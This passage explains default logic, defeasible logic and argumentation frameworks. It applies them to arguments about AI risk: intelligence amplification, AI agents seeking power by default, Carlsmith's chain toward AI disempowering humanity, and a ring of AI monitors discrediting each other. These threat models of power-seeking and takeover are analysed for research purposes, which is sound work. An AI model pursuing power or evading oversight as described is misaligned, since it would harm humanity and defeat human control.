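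Deleting the last rule makes aipp follow, even though nobody has shown that the complexity brake is unreal. The program no longer contains a reason for the brake, and it treats whatever it cannot derive as false. Brewka and colleagues describe the same assumption in databases, where a system answers that there is no five o'clock flight from Chicago to Dallas if the airline's database lists none. This works because airlines know their own timetables. No one has a comparable list of the obstacles to AI++, so an answer that depends on "not blocked" is only as reliable as the search for obstacles.

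Careless use of negation as failure can also leave a record with no stable model. The rule "a :- not a" has none, because a follows if it is absent and has no support if it is present. Adding that line to the amplification program leaves the whole program without one, even though a has nothing to do with AI. The matching default theory has no extension either. A theory that uses only Reiter's normal defaults, whose only justification is their own conclusion, always has at least one extension, but A's default is not normal.

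### Defeasible logic

The logician Donald Nute developed defeasible logic from the 1980s onwards. It has strict rules, written →, defeasible rules, written ⇒, and "defeaters", written ⤳, which can block a conclusion but never establish one. Nute's use of "defeater" is narrower than Pollock's. A superiority relation determines which rule prevails when two conflict.

In a widely used version of the logic, a statement q is defeasibly provable if the facts and strict rules establish it, or if all of the following hold:

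1. Some strict or defeasible rule for q has only provable conditions.
2. The facts and strict rules do not establish ¬q.
3. Every rule for ¬q either has a condition that is demonstrably unprovable or is inferior to some rule for q that has provable conditions and is not a mere blocker.

The amplification example then looks like this:

| Argument | Rules |
|---|---|
| A | AI+ ⇒ AI++ |
| D | ⇒ Dimin, and Dimin ⤳ ¬AI++ |
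| P | ⇒ Prop, and Prop ⤳ ¬Dimin |
| C | ⇒ ¬Prop |

A blocking rule suits D well because diminishing returns are a reason to withhold the prediction of AI++ but not much of a reason to predict that it will never come. With only A, D and P in the record, Prop is provable and blocks Dimin, so AI++ is provable. Once C is added, the rules for Prop and ¬Prop conflict and neither is superior, so neither statement is provable. Nothing then blocks Dimin, and AI++ is no longer provable.

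The logic program had two stable models for the conflict between P and C, whereas defeasible logic has one set of conclusions. A single set is easier to use, but defeasible logic treats a tie between P and C as a loss for P. Someone who considers P and C equally strong might prefer to leave D undecided, and A with it. If a modeller declares P's first rule superior to C's, AI++ is provable again.

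### A more specific exception

Suppose a record contains three statements about AI agents, which are systems that pursue goals. The first is that agents seek power by default. The second is that agents limited to one bounded task, such as sorting a single archive of photographs, are agents. The third is that, by default, these limited agents do not seek power. Now someone adds a particular agent with one bounded task to the record.

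As normal defaults, the two rules are

- Agent : Power / Power
- Bounded : ¬Power / ¬Power

and they yield two extensions. In one the agent seeks power, and in the other it doesn't. Brewka and colleagues get the same result for a professor who chairs her department, when professors normally teach and chairs normally do not. The general rule has as much standing as the specific one, although everyone would want the specific one to win. Circumscription gives two kinds of minimal model for the same reason.

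If the modeller adds that the rule for bounded agents is superior to the rule for agents, defeasible logic proves that the agent does not seek power. Without that statement, it proves neither that the agent seeks power nor that it does not.

The other systems also need an extra statement. The modeller can add ¬Bounded to the first default's justifications, or state as a strict rule that bounded agents are exceptions to the general rule. Antoniou's example of a strict exception comes from German law, under which foreigners who commit crimes usually face expulsion but political refugees do not. Exceptions can also have exceptions. In an exercise by Prakken, drivers ought not to drive side by side, but cyclists may unless they would cause an obstruction. One of his solutions is to write each exception into the rule it limits, which means editing an old rule for every new exception. Another is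 to rank the rules without changing their wording.

For bounded agents, a program can determine which rule is superior from the record itself. Poole (1985), in *On the Comparison of Theories*, proposed preferring the answer that rests on more specific knowledge. All bounded agents are agents but not all agents are bounded, so the program can compute that the second rule is more specific. This doesn't help with P and C, because neither concerns a special case of the other. A program will accept either ranking of the two, so whoever ranks them decides the dispute about AI++.

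A better policy is to make people argue for a ranking. In *Computational Argumentation*, Prakken (2025) describes two people who disagree about whether newspapers may report a politician's illness. One relies on a principle that protects private life, the other on a principle that allows publication of anything with public significance. The first then argues that privacy has priority in this case, because the illness is unlikely to affect the politician's work. The ranking is now a conclusion with its own premises, which the second speaker can attack.

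### What "by default" means

The sentence "agents seek power by default" has at least three meanings in writing about AI risk. It may mean that most agents would seek power, that agents seek power in normal conditions, or that people should assume they do until someone shows otherwise.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) makes the claim about most agents precise. He represents an agent's final goals by a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number between 0 and 1, and assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. Since nobody knows the goals, he draws the utility function at random. The draw must treat all outcomes alike and exclude no range of utilities, and the chance that every outcome has the same value must be zero. He defines power as the range of lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each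 outcome.

Tarsney proves that if one option keeps open every lottery that another does and adds some more, a random agent is more likely to choose it. If the first option extends the range in every direction, the agent will choose it with probability 1. Real options are rarely nested like this, however, and he also proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what random agents prefer. With four outcomes, his proof compares the following options:

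- The agent can rule out one outcome, and the other three are then equally likely.
- The agent can raise one outcome to a probability of 1/2, and the other three then have 1/6 each.

An agent that is happy with any outcome but one gets an expected utility of 1 from the first option and 5/6 from the second. An agent that wants only one of the four outcomes gets 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. So whether random agents tend to choose the first or the second depends on which kind of agent is more common, and we can't infer that from ignorance about their goals.

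The result is more useful for prediction if some agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, since the ability to bring about almost any outcome is attractive to an agent with almost any goals. It is less useful in a world of many competing agents, where seeking power has significant drawbacks. Tarsney does not claim that developers will produce agents with random goals, and he mostly leaves open how much more likely an agent is to choose the option that gives it more power. He adds that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be worrying.

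His framework also casts doubt on the rule about bounded tasks. An agent that cares only about sorting an archive, and is certain to finish, gains nothing from more power. But if its chance of finishing is 99%, any extra power that raises this figure also raises its expected utility, and a strict maximiser will take it if the gain outweighs the drawbacks. The bounded-task exception therefore depends on how the agent treats small improvements as well as on the size of the task, and a superiority relation cannot supply that information.

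Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to inferring how agents will behave from what is true of most goals. He targets theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which imply that most ways of reassigning rewards among states of the world favour keeping options open, and therefore avoiding shutdown. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave and where it does nothing but count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either developers can make agents harmless by offering them Dreamland, or counting states is a poor guide to what agents will pursue. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for the second view.

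He also separates the claim that power would help agents achieve their goals from the claim that they will pursue power. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he has other values too. An argument for catastrophe also needs the premise that agents will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

A claim about what happens under normal conditions doesn't depend on how often those conditions hold. A rowboat can cross a river if nothing is wrong with it, even if most of the boats in a particular harbour leak. McCarthy conceded that such a rule, taken literally, amounts to no more than "a boat can be used unless it can't", but he thought it was useful because it prompts people to plan on using the boat. Chalmers's phrase "absent defeaters" expresses a default of this kind, and he limited what counts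 as a defeater so that his claim wouldn't be trivial in the same way. For AI agents, "normal conditions" often means that developers have taken no special steps against power-seeking. If a training method reliably removed power-seeking, the default would not apply to agents trained with it, but this would not show that the default was false.

A default, an assumption that holds until someone shows otherwise, can be reasonable even when it is probably wrong. Antoniou gives the presumption of innocence as an example, written accused : innocent / innocent, and notes that people may adopt a default that is not the most probable option when the alternative could lead to disaster. A laboratory might likewise treat every new model as power-seeking until tests show that it is safe, even if it believes that most new models are harmless.

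The formula Agent : Power / Power fits all three meanings, although each calls for different evidence. Survey results on many kinds of agents would count against a claim about most agents, but they would not directly refute a claim about unmodified agents or permit a laboratory to drop its precaution. Recording only the formula also makes it easy to switch meanings mid-argument, for example by citing Tarsney's theorem about random goals and then concluding that a particular developer must prove its model safe.

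### Chains of defaults

The best-known argument that AI will seek power has six steps. Thorstad takes it from Joe Carlsmith, who set it out in a 2021 report. By 2070,

1. it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents,
2. there will be strong incentives to build them,
3. it will be much harder to build aligned agents than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy,
4. some misaligned agents will seek power over humans in high-impact ways,
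5. this will grow into the complete disempowerment of humanity, and
6. that disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

If the six steps are written as normal defaults, each with the previous step as its prerequisite, they have exactly one extension, which contains all six conclusions. This follows from a theorem reported by Brewka and colleagues that if the conclusions of all the normal defaults are consistent with each other and with the facts, the only extension contains every one of them. The catastrophe in step 6 therefore has the same standing as the affordable agents in step 1. But if each step has an independent probability of 0.9, the probability that all six hold is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. Circumscription, logic programs and defeasible logic don't weaken the conclusion along such a chain either. This is the main objection to using these logics for long arguments about risk.

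One reply is that the figure of 0.53 depends on what 0.9 means. If 0.9 is the probability of each step given the earlier ones, which is how Carlsmith set up his premises, multiplication is correct without any assumption of independence. If it is the probability of each step taken separately, and nobody knows how the steps are related, the probability of all six could be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.9. A catastrophe could also come about in another way, so the probability of the chain is only a lower limit on the probability of catastrophe. These points matter for the estimate, but they don't explain why a logic should completely ignore the loss of probability along the chain.

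McCarthy denied that probabilities could replace nonmonotonic reasoning. He doubted that a whole situation, such as the one in the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, has a probability at all. His main point was that people form the ordinary interpretation of a problem before they think of bridges or sea monsters, so they need some way of reaching that interpretation first. This is a good account of how reasoning starts, but it is less helpful for Carlsmith's premises, because critics have already identified the doubtful steps and the remaining question is how doubtful they are.

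The best reply depends on what the defaults mean. If each step holds in normal conditions, and conditions are normal for every step at once, the conclusion follows, and the only doubt is whether conditions are that normal. If the steps are presumptions that people adopt for safety, they are not estimates of probability. The objection succeeds if the defaults are claims about most cases. Even if most agents seek power and most attempts to disempower humanity succeed, it does not follow that most agents disempower humanity.

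Long chains also raise the question of which step failed when the conclusion turns out to be false. Suppose 2070 has passed without an existential catastrophe, and someone adds only this fact to the record. The first five defaults still apply, so in the single extension AI has completely disempowered humanity but this was not a catastrophe. Adding that humanity is still in charge moves the failure back one step, so that misaligned agents seek power in high-impact ways and fail. Default logic always places the failure at the last step it can. Circumscription does better here because it leaves open which of the six rules met an exception. It can do this because it allows conditionals to be read backward, the same feature that lost the direction of attack in the amplification example.

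To limit accumulated doubt, a modeller can assign a probability to each rule and accept a conclusion only if the product along the chain stays above a threshold. With a threshold of one half, the conclusion of Carlsmith's six-step argument would be accepted if each step had probability 0.9 (a product of about 0.53), but a seventh step of the same strength would lower the product to about 0.48, and the conclusion would be rejected. The modeller has to justify both the threshold and the 0.9, since neither comes from the logic.

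## Attack between arguments and what may be accepted

In default logic and logic programs, readers have to work out from the formulas which arguments attack which. The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, left out the formulas and recorded only the attacks. He wanted to make precise the saying that whoever has the last word laughs best.

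In his opening example, two people whose countries are at war argue about who is blocking negotiations. The first says that his government cannot negotiate with a government that does not recognise it. The second answers that his government does not recognise hers either. The first replies that hers is a terrorist government, which would justify the refusal. If the exchange ends there, the first speaker has won, because his last argument rebuts the only objection to his first and is itself unanswered.

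### Extensions and labels

Dung defines an argumentation framework as a pair (Args, Attacks), where Args is a set of arguments and Attacks is a set of ordered pairs of those arguments. A pair (X, Y) in Attacks means that X attacks Y. The framework contains nothing else, so a program cannot use it to determine what an argument claims, how strong it is, or whether an attack rebuts, undercuts or undermines its target.

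A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks a member. It defends an argument if it attacks everything that attacks that argument. It is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members. Dung then distinguishes four kinds of extension:

- A complete extension is an admissible set that contains every argument it defends.
- The grounded extension is the smallest complete extension.
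- A preferred extension is an admissible set that is not part of any larger admissible set.
- A stable extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it.

Labels give the same results and are often easier to use. In the version Prakken presents, an argument is in exactly when all its attackers are out, and out exactly when at least one attacker is in. Any other argument is undecided. Each labelling that obeys these rules corresponds to one complete extension, made up of the arguments that are in. The grounded extension has as few arguments in as possible, a preferred extension has as many as possible, and a stable extension leaves none undecided.

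In a finite framework, a program can find the grounded extension in rounds. It starts by accepting the arguments that have no attackers, then in each round adds the arguments that the accepted ones defend, and stops when a round adds nothing. Preferred extensions can take much longer to find in a large framework with many cycles.

Every framework has exactly one grounded extension and at least one preferred extension, but some have no stable extension. Dung also proved that a framework with no infinite chain of attacks has only one complete extension, which is also grounded, preferred and stable. In a finite framework, an infinite chain requires a cycle, so a finite record without cycles has the same single extension under all four definitions.

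When there are several preferred extensions, a sceptical reasoner accepts only arguments that belong to all of them, while a credulous reasoner accepts any argument that belongs to at least one. Prakken thinks the right attitude depends on the purpose. A judge deciding whether a suspect is guilty should be sceptical, but a software agent with two conflicting goals can be credulous and achieve at least one of them. Similarly, someone who forecasts AI++ should be able to show that A belongs to every preferred extension, whereas a laboratory has reason to prepare for AI++ even if A belongs to only one.

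### The amplification example step by step

Suppose the record contains A, D and P, with D attacking A and P attacking D. Nothing attacks P, so P is in after the first round. P attacks D, which is A's only attacker, so A is in after the second. The third round adds nothing, so the grounded extension is {P, A}.

Now someone adds C, which attacks P. Only C has no attackers, so it alone is in after the first round. C defends D, so D is in after the second round, and the process stops. The grounded extension is {C, D}, and A is out. Neither record has a cycle, so each one's grounded extension is also its only preferred and only stable extension.

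This result depends on D's attack on A being one-way. If A also attacked D, A would be undecided, and the preferred extensions would be {C, D} and {C, A}. A one-way attack is the better choice because D targets a step in Chalmers's induction, and A contains no independent support for that step.

Finally, let P also attack C. Every argument now has an attacker, so the first round adds nothing and the grounded extension is empty. The two preferred extensions, {C, D} and {P, A}, are both stable. A sceptical reasoner accepts none of the four arguments. A credulous reasoner accepts each of them, although no extension contains both A and D. This treats the tie more naturally than defeasible logic does.

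An undecided argument can still prevent another argument from being in. In the grounded labelling, P is undecided, but it keeps D from being in because no argument that is in attacks P. Prakken mentions the name "zombie arguments" for such arguments, since P is neither alive nor fully dead.

Prakken describes a two-player game for testing whether an argument belongs to the grounded extension. The proponent puts forward the argument, and the players then take turns attacking each other's last move, starting with the opponent. The proponent may not repeat an argument, and may attack only with arguments that the target does not attack. A player who cannot move loses. The argument belongs to the grounded extension exactly when the proponent can win whatever the opponent does. In the first record, the proponent plays A, the opponent plays D, the proponent plays P, and the opponent has no move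 left. With C in the record, the opponent can answer P with C. Adding an attack from P on C does not help the proponent, who has already used P and could not use it against C anyway, because C attacks P.

*Arguing about Artificial Intelligence* reports the same reversals in a machine-readable map of Chalmers's arguments. At first the amplification premise and the objections to it were on an equal footing, which gave two extensions, one with all the objections and one with the premise. Adding Chalmers's replies, such as that AI+ would greatly value creating still greater AI and that resources would probably be sufficient, gave a single extension, in which the premise was acceptable. Adding the complexity brake as an attack on proportionality gave a single extension in which the premise was not acceptable, and making the brake and proportionality attack each other brought back two extensions.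 The matching reversals are not further evidence about AI, because they follow from drawing the same attacks. The paper concludes that breaking the deadlock means looking more closely at the opposing arguments.

### Frameworks and logic programs

Dung showed that several nonmonotonic logics are special cases of his theory. To translate a logic program, he treats each way of deriving an atom as an argument whose assumptions are the "not" conditions used in the derivation. For every atom, he adds an argument that assumes the atom is false. One argument attacks another if its conclusion contradicts one of the other's assumptions.

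This framework's stable extensions correspond exactly to the program's stable models, and its grounded extension corresponds to the program's well-founded model, a more cautious interpretation that can leave an atom neither true nor false. The six-line program for the amplification dispute had two stable models for the same reason the framework with a mutual attack has two stable extensions. Dung proved similar results for other systems. Reiter's extensions in default logic correspond to stable extensions. In a finite framework, the arguments that survive in Pollock's theory are those in the grounded extension.

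He also translated in the other direction. Two rules are enough to turn any framework into a logic program:

```
acc(X) :- not defeat(X).
defeat(X) :- attack(Y,X), acc(Y).
```

A logic program can define acceptability with two rules. An argument is acceptable if nothing defeats it, and an acceptable argument defeats whatever it attacks. The rest of the program lists the attacks, in lines such as "attack(d,a)." and "attack(p,d).". Current solvers also need a list of the arguments. The program's stable models correspond to the stable extensions, and its well-founded model corresponds to the grounded extension.

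### New evidence about feedback loops

Thorstad supported D with figures from drug and semiconductor research, but there is now an estimate for AI itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, study a feedback loop in which better AI helps researchers find more efficient algorithms, which in turn make AI better. They ask when progress would accelerate even if outside inputs, such as human labour and training compute, stopped growing. This "self-sustaining acceleration" occurs in their model if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

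- the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort,
- the percentage increase in effective research effort from a 1% increase in AI capability, and
- the percentage increase in AI capability from a 1% increase in algorithmic efficiency.

Cunningham and colleagues set the first number at 1, because they assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year. The third is about 6.5 if capability is the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. The second therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index must make AI research at least 15% more productive. Using reports of how much AI speeds up engineers' work, they put the actual figure at around 9% since coding agents appeared. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not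 currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, although the loops seem to be strengthening.

Let E be the argument that today's feedback loops are too weak for AI++ to follow soon after AI+. If E attacks A and nothing attacks E, no extension contains A, however the dispute between P and C turns out. Let S be the reply that E concerns present systems, while A concerns AI+. If S attacks E, A's status again depends on the unresolved dispute between P and C.

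S is a strong reply. Cunningham and colleagues find that the effect of capability on research productivity has been increasing, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In a July note for METR (2026), which measures AI capabilities, two of them called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) ran a simple simulation in which AI fully automates software research and does 5% of the research in other sectors. The simulation reached a singularity within six years. AI+ should be able to do software research at least as well as humans, so by the time AI+ exists the loops could be much stronger than the 9% figure suggests.

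The estimate behind E is also sensitive to its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues list one existing estimate in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. With that figure and the others unchanged, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort as a whole is growing faster than the calculation assumes, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

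The modeller chooses whether E attacks A. Chalmers allows decades for the step to AI++, and human labour and computing power may keep growing during that time. Even without such growth, if the condition fails, progress in the simplest version of the model slows in percentage terms but never stops. E therefore defeats A only with the further premise that AI++ would require self-sustaining acceleration. A also survives the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that growth towards infinity in a finite time is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, because AI++ is a finite level of intelligence and Ord describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite.

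A modeller could let E attack P instead, on the grounds that a weak loop is evidence against proportionate gains. A modeller could also build an argument, R, from the finding that the effect of capability on research productivity has been increasing. R attacks D, since D implies that this effect should shrink. The table starts from the record in which P and C attack each other.

| Added to the record | Grounded extension | Preferred extensions | A |
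|---|---|---|---|
| E attacks A | {E} | {E, C, D} and {E, P} | out |
| E attacks P | {E, C, D} | {E, C, D} | out |
| E attacks A, S attacks E | {S} | {S, C, D} and {S, P, A} | undecided |
| R attacks D | {R, A} | {R, A, P} and {R, A, C} | in |

E and R come from the same study, but they have opposite effects on A. If the record contains both, with E attacking A, then A is out. If we add S and it attacks only E, A is in, because R has already removed D. But anyone who rejects E because it concerns present systems should reject R for the same reason. If S attacks both, the tie between {S, C, D} and {S, P, A} returns.

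Two works from October 2026 are relevant to R and D. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that growing AI participation in research does not by itself demonstrate a sustained process of self-improvement, which is a reason not to infer too much from R. According to *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), further improvements can take more work and still arrive faster, provided that more contributors work in parallel and build on shared results. D could then be true without being a good objection to A. Dung's framework cannot express this neatly. Adding an argument against D would cause D to be rejected, even though D may be correct, so the modeller has to delete the attack from D to A by hand.

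### Cycles, self-attack and reinstatement

Suppose a laboratory uses three AI monitors, and each reports that the next one in a ring is faulty and that its reports are worthless. If we accept the first monitor's report, we must reject the second's and therefore accept the third's. But the third report attacks the first, so we must also reject the first, which is a contradiction. Rejecting the first report leads to a contradiction in the same way. All three reports are therefore undecided, the grounded and preferred extensions are empty, and there is no stable extension.

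With four monitors in the ring, there are two preferred extensions, each containing every other monitor's report. A sceptical reasoner still accepts none of the reports, but the extra monitor can change the status of other arguments. Suppose each report also contradicts the claim that a certain transcript is genuine. The argument for that claim is out in both preferred extensions with four monitors, but undecided with three. It is hard to see why adding a monitor should change the argument's status, so the grounded labelling, which leaves it undecided in both cases, seems better.

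If no accepted argument outside the ring of three attacks any of its members, the whole record has no stable extension, just as one careless rule left the amplification program without a stable model. Dung argued, against the view of many researchers, that a record without a stable extension need not contain a mistake. He gave the example of three people who each love the next in a circle, so that no marriage among them would last. The framework describes this situation correctly but has no stable extension. If the record also includes two people who love each other, its preferred extension contains their marriage. Preferred and grounded extensions would likewise keep a dispute about monitors from affecting unrelated arguments about amplification.

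An argument can also attack itself. Suppose an expert says that nobody should trust experts about AI, and someone accepts this conclusion on the expert's authority. The conclusion undermines the argument's own premise that the expert is trustworthy. No conflict-free set can contain the argument, so it is never in. But it is out only if an argument that is in attacks it. Otherwise it stays undecided, and no argument it attacks can be in, even a sound forecast by other experts. Most people would want to discard the self-attacking argument and keep the forecast, but Prakken thinks the issue is subtler and that a proper treatment has to consider the internal structure of arguments.

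Reinstatement raises a different difficulty. When P defeats D, A regains exactly the status it had before anyone raised D. This is reasonable if P shows that D was mistaken, but full restoration gives the wrong answer in some well-known kinds of cases. Suppose that safety tests of frontier models normally take more than ten weeks, tests of minor updates normally take less than two, and tests of minor updates with new tools normally take at least two. A laboratory is about to test a minor update with new tools. The third rule gives an argument against the conclusion that the tests will take less than two weeks, which was the only objection to the conclusion that they will take more than ten. The ten-week argument is therefore accepted again, although all the evidence suggests that the tests will take much closer to two weeks.

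A defender can reply that the record lacks an attack. Minor updates are exceptions to the ten-week rule, even when they come with new tools. Adding an undercutting argument based on this exception would prevent the ten-week argument from being accepted. The reply is correct, but the modeller must first notice the wrong answer and work out which attack is missing.

In the amplification example, full restoration of A is doubtful because the evidence for P is weak. Someone who finds D plausible and P unconvincing should have less confidence in A than before hearing either, but A is labelled "in" both before and after. The labels do not distinguish an argument that has been defended against a serious objection from one that has had no objections.

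### Arguments that nobody has attacked

The most serious objection to Dung's theory is that an argument without attackers is accepted, however weak it is. In his opening example, the charge of terrorism is accepted only because the exchange stops there. In a chain where each argument attacks the one before, whoever adds the last argument decides the result, because the first argument is accepted if the chain has an odd number of arguments and rejected if it has an even number.

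The list by AI Impacts shows how misleading it can be to accept or reject arguments based only on which ones attack which. If each of its twenty counterarguments attacks the argument it accompanies, all ten arguments for existential risk are rejected, because the list includes no replies to the counterarguments. All twenty counterarguments are accepted, including the six that object only that something is unclear. If someone then added a poor reply to each counterargument, all ten arguments would be accepted.

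The research on feedback loops provides further objections to A. A shortage of data, or of computing power for training or experiments, could limit progress. AI might improve only some of the algorithms that matter, or become better at AI research without getting much better at anything else. In the note for METR, Cunningham and his co-author say they do not find the evidence for any of these possibilities overwhelming. Yet if a modeller recorded any one of them as an attack on A and nobody added a reply, A would be labelled out.

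The labels describe only what follows from the arguments recorded so far, but someone who reads that A is out will easily take it as a verdict on A itself. Publishing the unattacked arguments with the result would help. In the record where C attacks P, P attacks D and D attacks A, only C is unattacked, so a reader would know that the rejection of A depends on C, the complexity brake.

Another way to limit selective recording is to have a program generate the arguments. Prakken notes that a framework may contain all the arguments that a given logic can construct from a given set of premises, although the theory also applies when people have constructed only some of them. A program that constructs them all will not leave out an inconvenient reply that follows from the premises, but it cannot make up for a missing premise, so the selection of premises still affects the result.

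*Arguing about Artificial Intelligence* suggests a stricter policy of not accepting claims with unanswered questions. If a question counts as an ordinary attacker, anyone could put a claim out just by asking one, because an unanswered question has no attackers. A better encoding is to let each unanswered question attack itself as well as the claim. The question is then undecided, and so is the claim if it has no other attackers. If that claim is a weak objection to an argument A, and A's only attacker, then A is undecided instead of out. But people could leave every argument undecided by asking enough questions, so someone has to decide which questions deserve an answer.

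## Arguments with internal structure

In Dung's theory, a person decides which arguments attack which, and no program can check those decisions. ASPIC+ keeps Dung's extensions but builds each argument from premises and rules, so a program can work out the attacks. The modeller chooses the logic, and ASPIC+ defines what counts as an argument, an attack and a defeat. ASPIC+ was developed from ASPIC, a framework Prakken and several colleagues reported in 2006.

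### Arguments as trees

A modeller has to supply four things:

- a logical language with negation,
- strict rules, written φ₁, …, φₙ → φ, and defeasible rules, written φ₁, …, φₙ ⇒ φ,
- names for the defeasible rules, where the name of a rule is itself a sentence, meaning that the rule applies, and
- a knowledge base, made up of unassailable axioms and ordinary premises.

The smallest argument is a single item from the knowledge base. If there are arguments for all the conditions of a rule, applying the rule to them gives a larger argument, and the smaller ones become its subarguments. The result is a tree with premises at the bottom and a conclusion at the top. Suppose a laboratory's tests of a model found no deception:

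- T₁: Clean (an ordinary premise)
- T₂: T₁ ⇒ Honest (by a defeasible rule named t)
- T₃: T₂ → ¬Lies (by a strict rule that honest models do not lie about refunds)

Each of the three kinds of attack now has a specific target. An argument for ¬Honest rebuts T₂, because T₂ concludes Honest by a defeasible rule. An argument for ¬t undercuts T₂, because its conclusion is that the rule does not apply. An argument for ¬Clean undermines T₁. An attack on a subargument also counts against every argument built on it, so all three attacks count against T₃.

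No argument can attack the step from T₂ to T₃. Strict rules have no names, so no sentence can deny that they apply, and ASPIC+ does not allow rebuttals of strictly derived conclusions. As Prakken argues, evidence against such a conclusion is evidence against something earlier in the argument. A customer's log that shows the model lying about a refund therefore has no effect on T₃ until the modeller adds the reversed rule Lies → ¬Honest, which allows an argument from the log to rebut T₂.

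### From attacks to defeats

An attack may fail because the attacker is too weak. The modeller supplies a preference ordering over arguments. A rebutting or undermining attack succeeds, and so counts as a defeat, unless the subargument it targets is strictly stronger than the attacker. Undercutting attacks always succeed. The arguments and defeats form a Dung framework, and its grounded, preferred and stable extensions determine which arguments a reasoner may accept.

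Ranking every argument by hand would be laborious, so modellers normally rank the rules and premises and derive the ranking of arguments from them. The last-link principle compares the last defeasible rule in each argument, while the weakest-link principle compares all the fallible premises and rules. Modellers usually count one set of rules as weaker than another if it contains a rule weaker than every rule in the other.

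Prakken illustrates the difference between last link and weakest link with someone who snores in a university library. Snoring is presumably misbehaviour (a weak rule), the library may refuse entry to people who misbehave (a strong rule), and it may not refuse entry to professors (a rule of middling strength). If the snorer is a professor, last link compares only the two rules about entry, so the library may refuse. Weakest link also considers the weak rule about snoring, so the library may not refuse. In a second example with the same structure, someone born in Scotland is presumably Scottish, Scots presumably like whisky, and people devoted to fitness presumably do not. Here weakest link seems better, because doubt about whether the person is Scottish should carry over to the conclusion about whisky. Last link seems better for legal and other norms.

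Forecasts about AI resemble the whisky case, and rules about what a laboratory must do resemble the library case. Many arguments about AI risk contain both, for example when a forecast of danger leads to a demand for isolation, so the modeller has to choose one principle or build a mixed one. Neither principle accounts for the number of steps in an argument. Under weakest link, an argument with six rules of equal strength is as strong as an argument with one such rule, so the principle still doesn't represent the doubt that accumulates along Carlsmith's six premises.

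Last link also ranks any argument that uses a defeasible rule below any argument that uses none, including a bare premise. A defeasible argument can therefore never defeat an ordinary premise, however doubtful the premise is. To avoid this problem, a contested claim can be recorded as a defeasible rule without conditions, such as "⇒ Orth". Prakken mentions this as one of two ways to represent disputable facts. An attack on the claim is then technically a rebuttal, although it serves the same purpose as undermining.

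### The amplification example with rules

This example treats AI+ as an axiom and represents the evidence as three ordinary premises: good ideas get harder to find (Ideas), Turing's modest advantage over other people let him design a computer (Turing), and theories of intelligence get more and more complicated (Brake).

| Argument | Rules |
|---|---|
| A (amplification) | a: AI+ ⇒ AI++ |
| D (diminishing returns) | d: Ideas ⇒ Dimin, and u: Dimin ⇒ ¬a |
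| P (proportionality) | p: Turing ⇒ Prop |
| C (complexity brake) | c: Brake ⇒ ¬Prop |

Two strict rules, Prop → ¬Dimin and Dimin → ¬Prop, record that proportionate and diminishing returns exclude each other.

D undercuts A, so this attack is one-way. But the program finds that P and D attack each other, as do C and P, because the arguments in each pair contradict each other's conclusions. The simple chain, in which C attacks P and P attacks D, therefore relied on two unstated assumptions, that C is stronger than P and that P is stronger than D. The table gives A's status under the last-link principle for several rankings.

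| Ranking of rules | A, D and P in the record | C added |
|---|---|---|
| No ranking | undecided | undecided |
| p above d, c above p | in | out |
| p above d, c and p equal | in | undecided |

The results of the original chain appear only in the second row. P rests on a comparison between two humans, and D on decades of research productivity figures, so ranking p above d is hard to justify. If d ranks above p, A is out even without C.

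A modeller who thinks that C only makes the Turing comparison uninformative could replace c with Brake ⇒ ¬p. This rule is an undercutter, so it needs no ranking, but it leaves open whether gains are proportionate.

### Attacks on assumptions

Assumption-based argumentation, which Bondarenko, Dung, Kowalski and Toni set out in 1997, has one kind of attack. The modeller marks some sentences as assumptions and gives each a contrary. An argument uses rules to derive a conclusion from assumptions, and it attacks another argument if its conclusion is the contrary of one of that argument's assumptions. In this framework, A would use the rule that AI+ and "nothing unusual" lead to AI++, where "nothing unusual" is an assumption with the contrary Blocked. Once the reasoner accepts an argument for Blocked, the assumption is defeated and doesn't have to be deleted, unlike the deductivist's premise ¬Blocked.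 The condition "not blocked" in a logic program works the same way as the assumption.

Pandžić (2022), in *A logic of defeasible argumentation*, sees the two treatments of undercutting as describing different levels. ASPIC+ excludes a rule that does not apply in the circumstances, whereas assumption-based argumentation removes an assumption needed to justify the rule. The choice makes little practical difference for the amplification dispute, but ASPIC+ has the advantage of showing which objections target an inference and which target a claim.

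### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the usual argument for existential risk to two premises:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control (Sing).
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals (Orth).
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity (Risk).

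They accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In Sing it means general intelligence, or abilities like those of humans but far greater in virtually every domain, while in Orth it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to given goals. Even if general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, Orth would hold only for that part of it. If the premises do use the word in two senses, they do not combine to support Risk.

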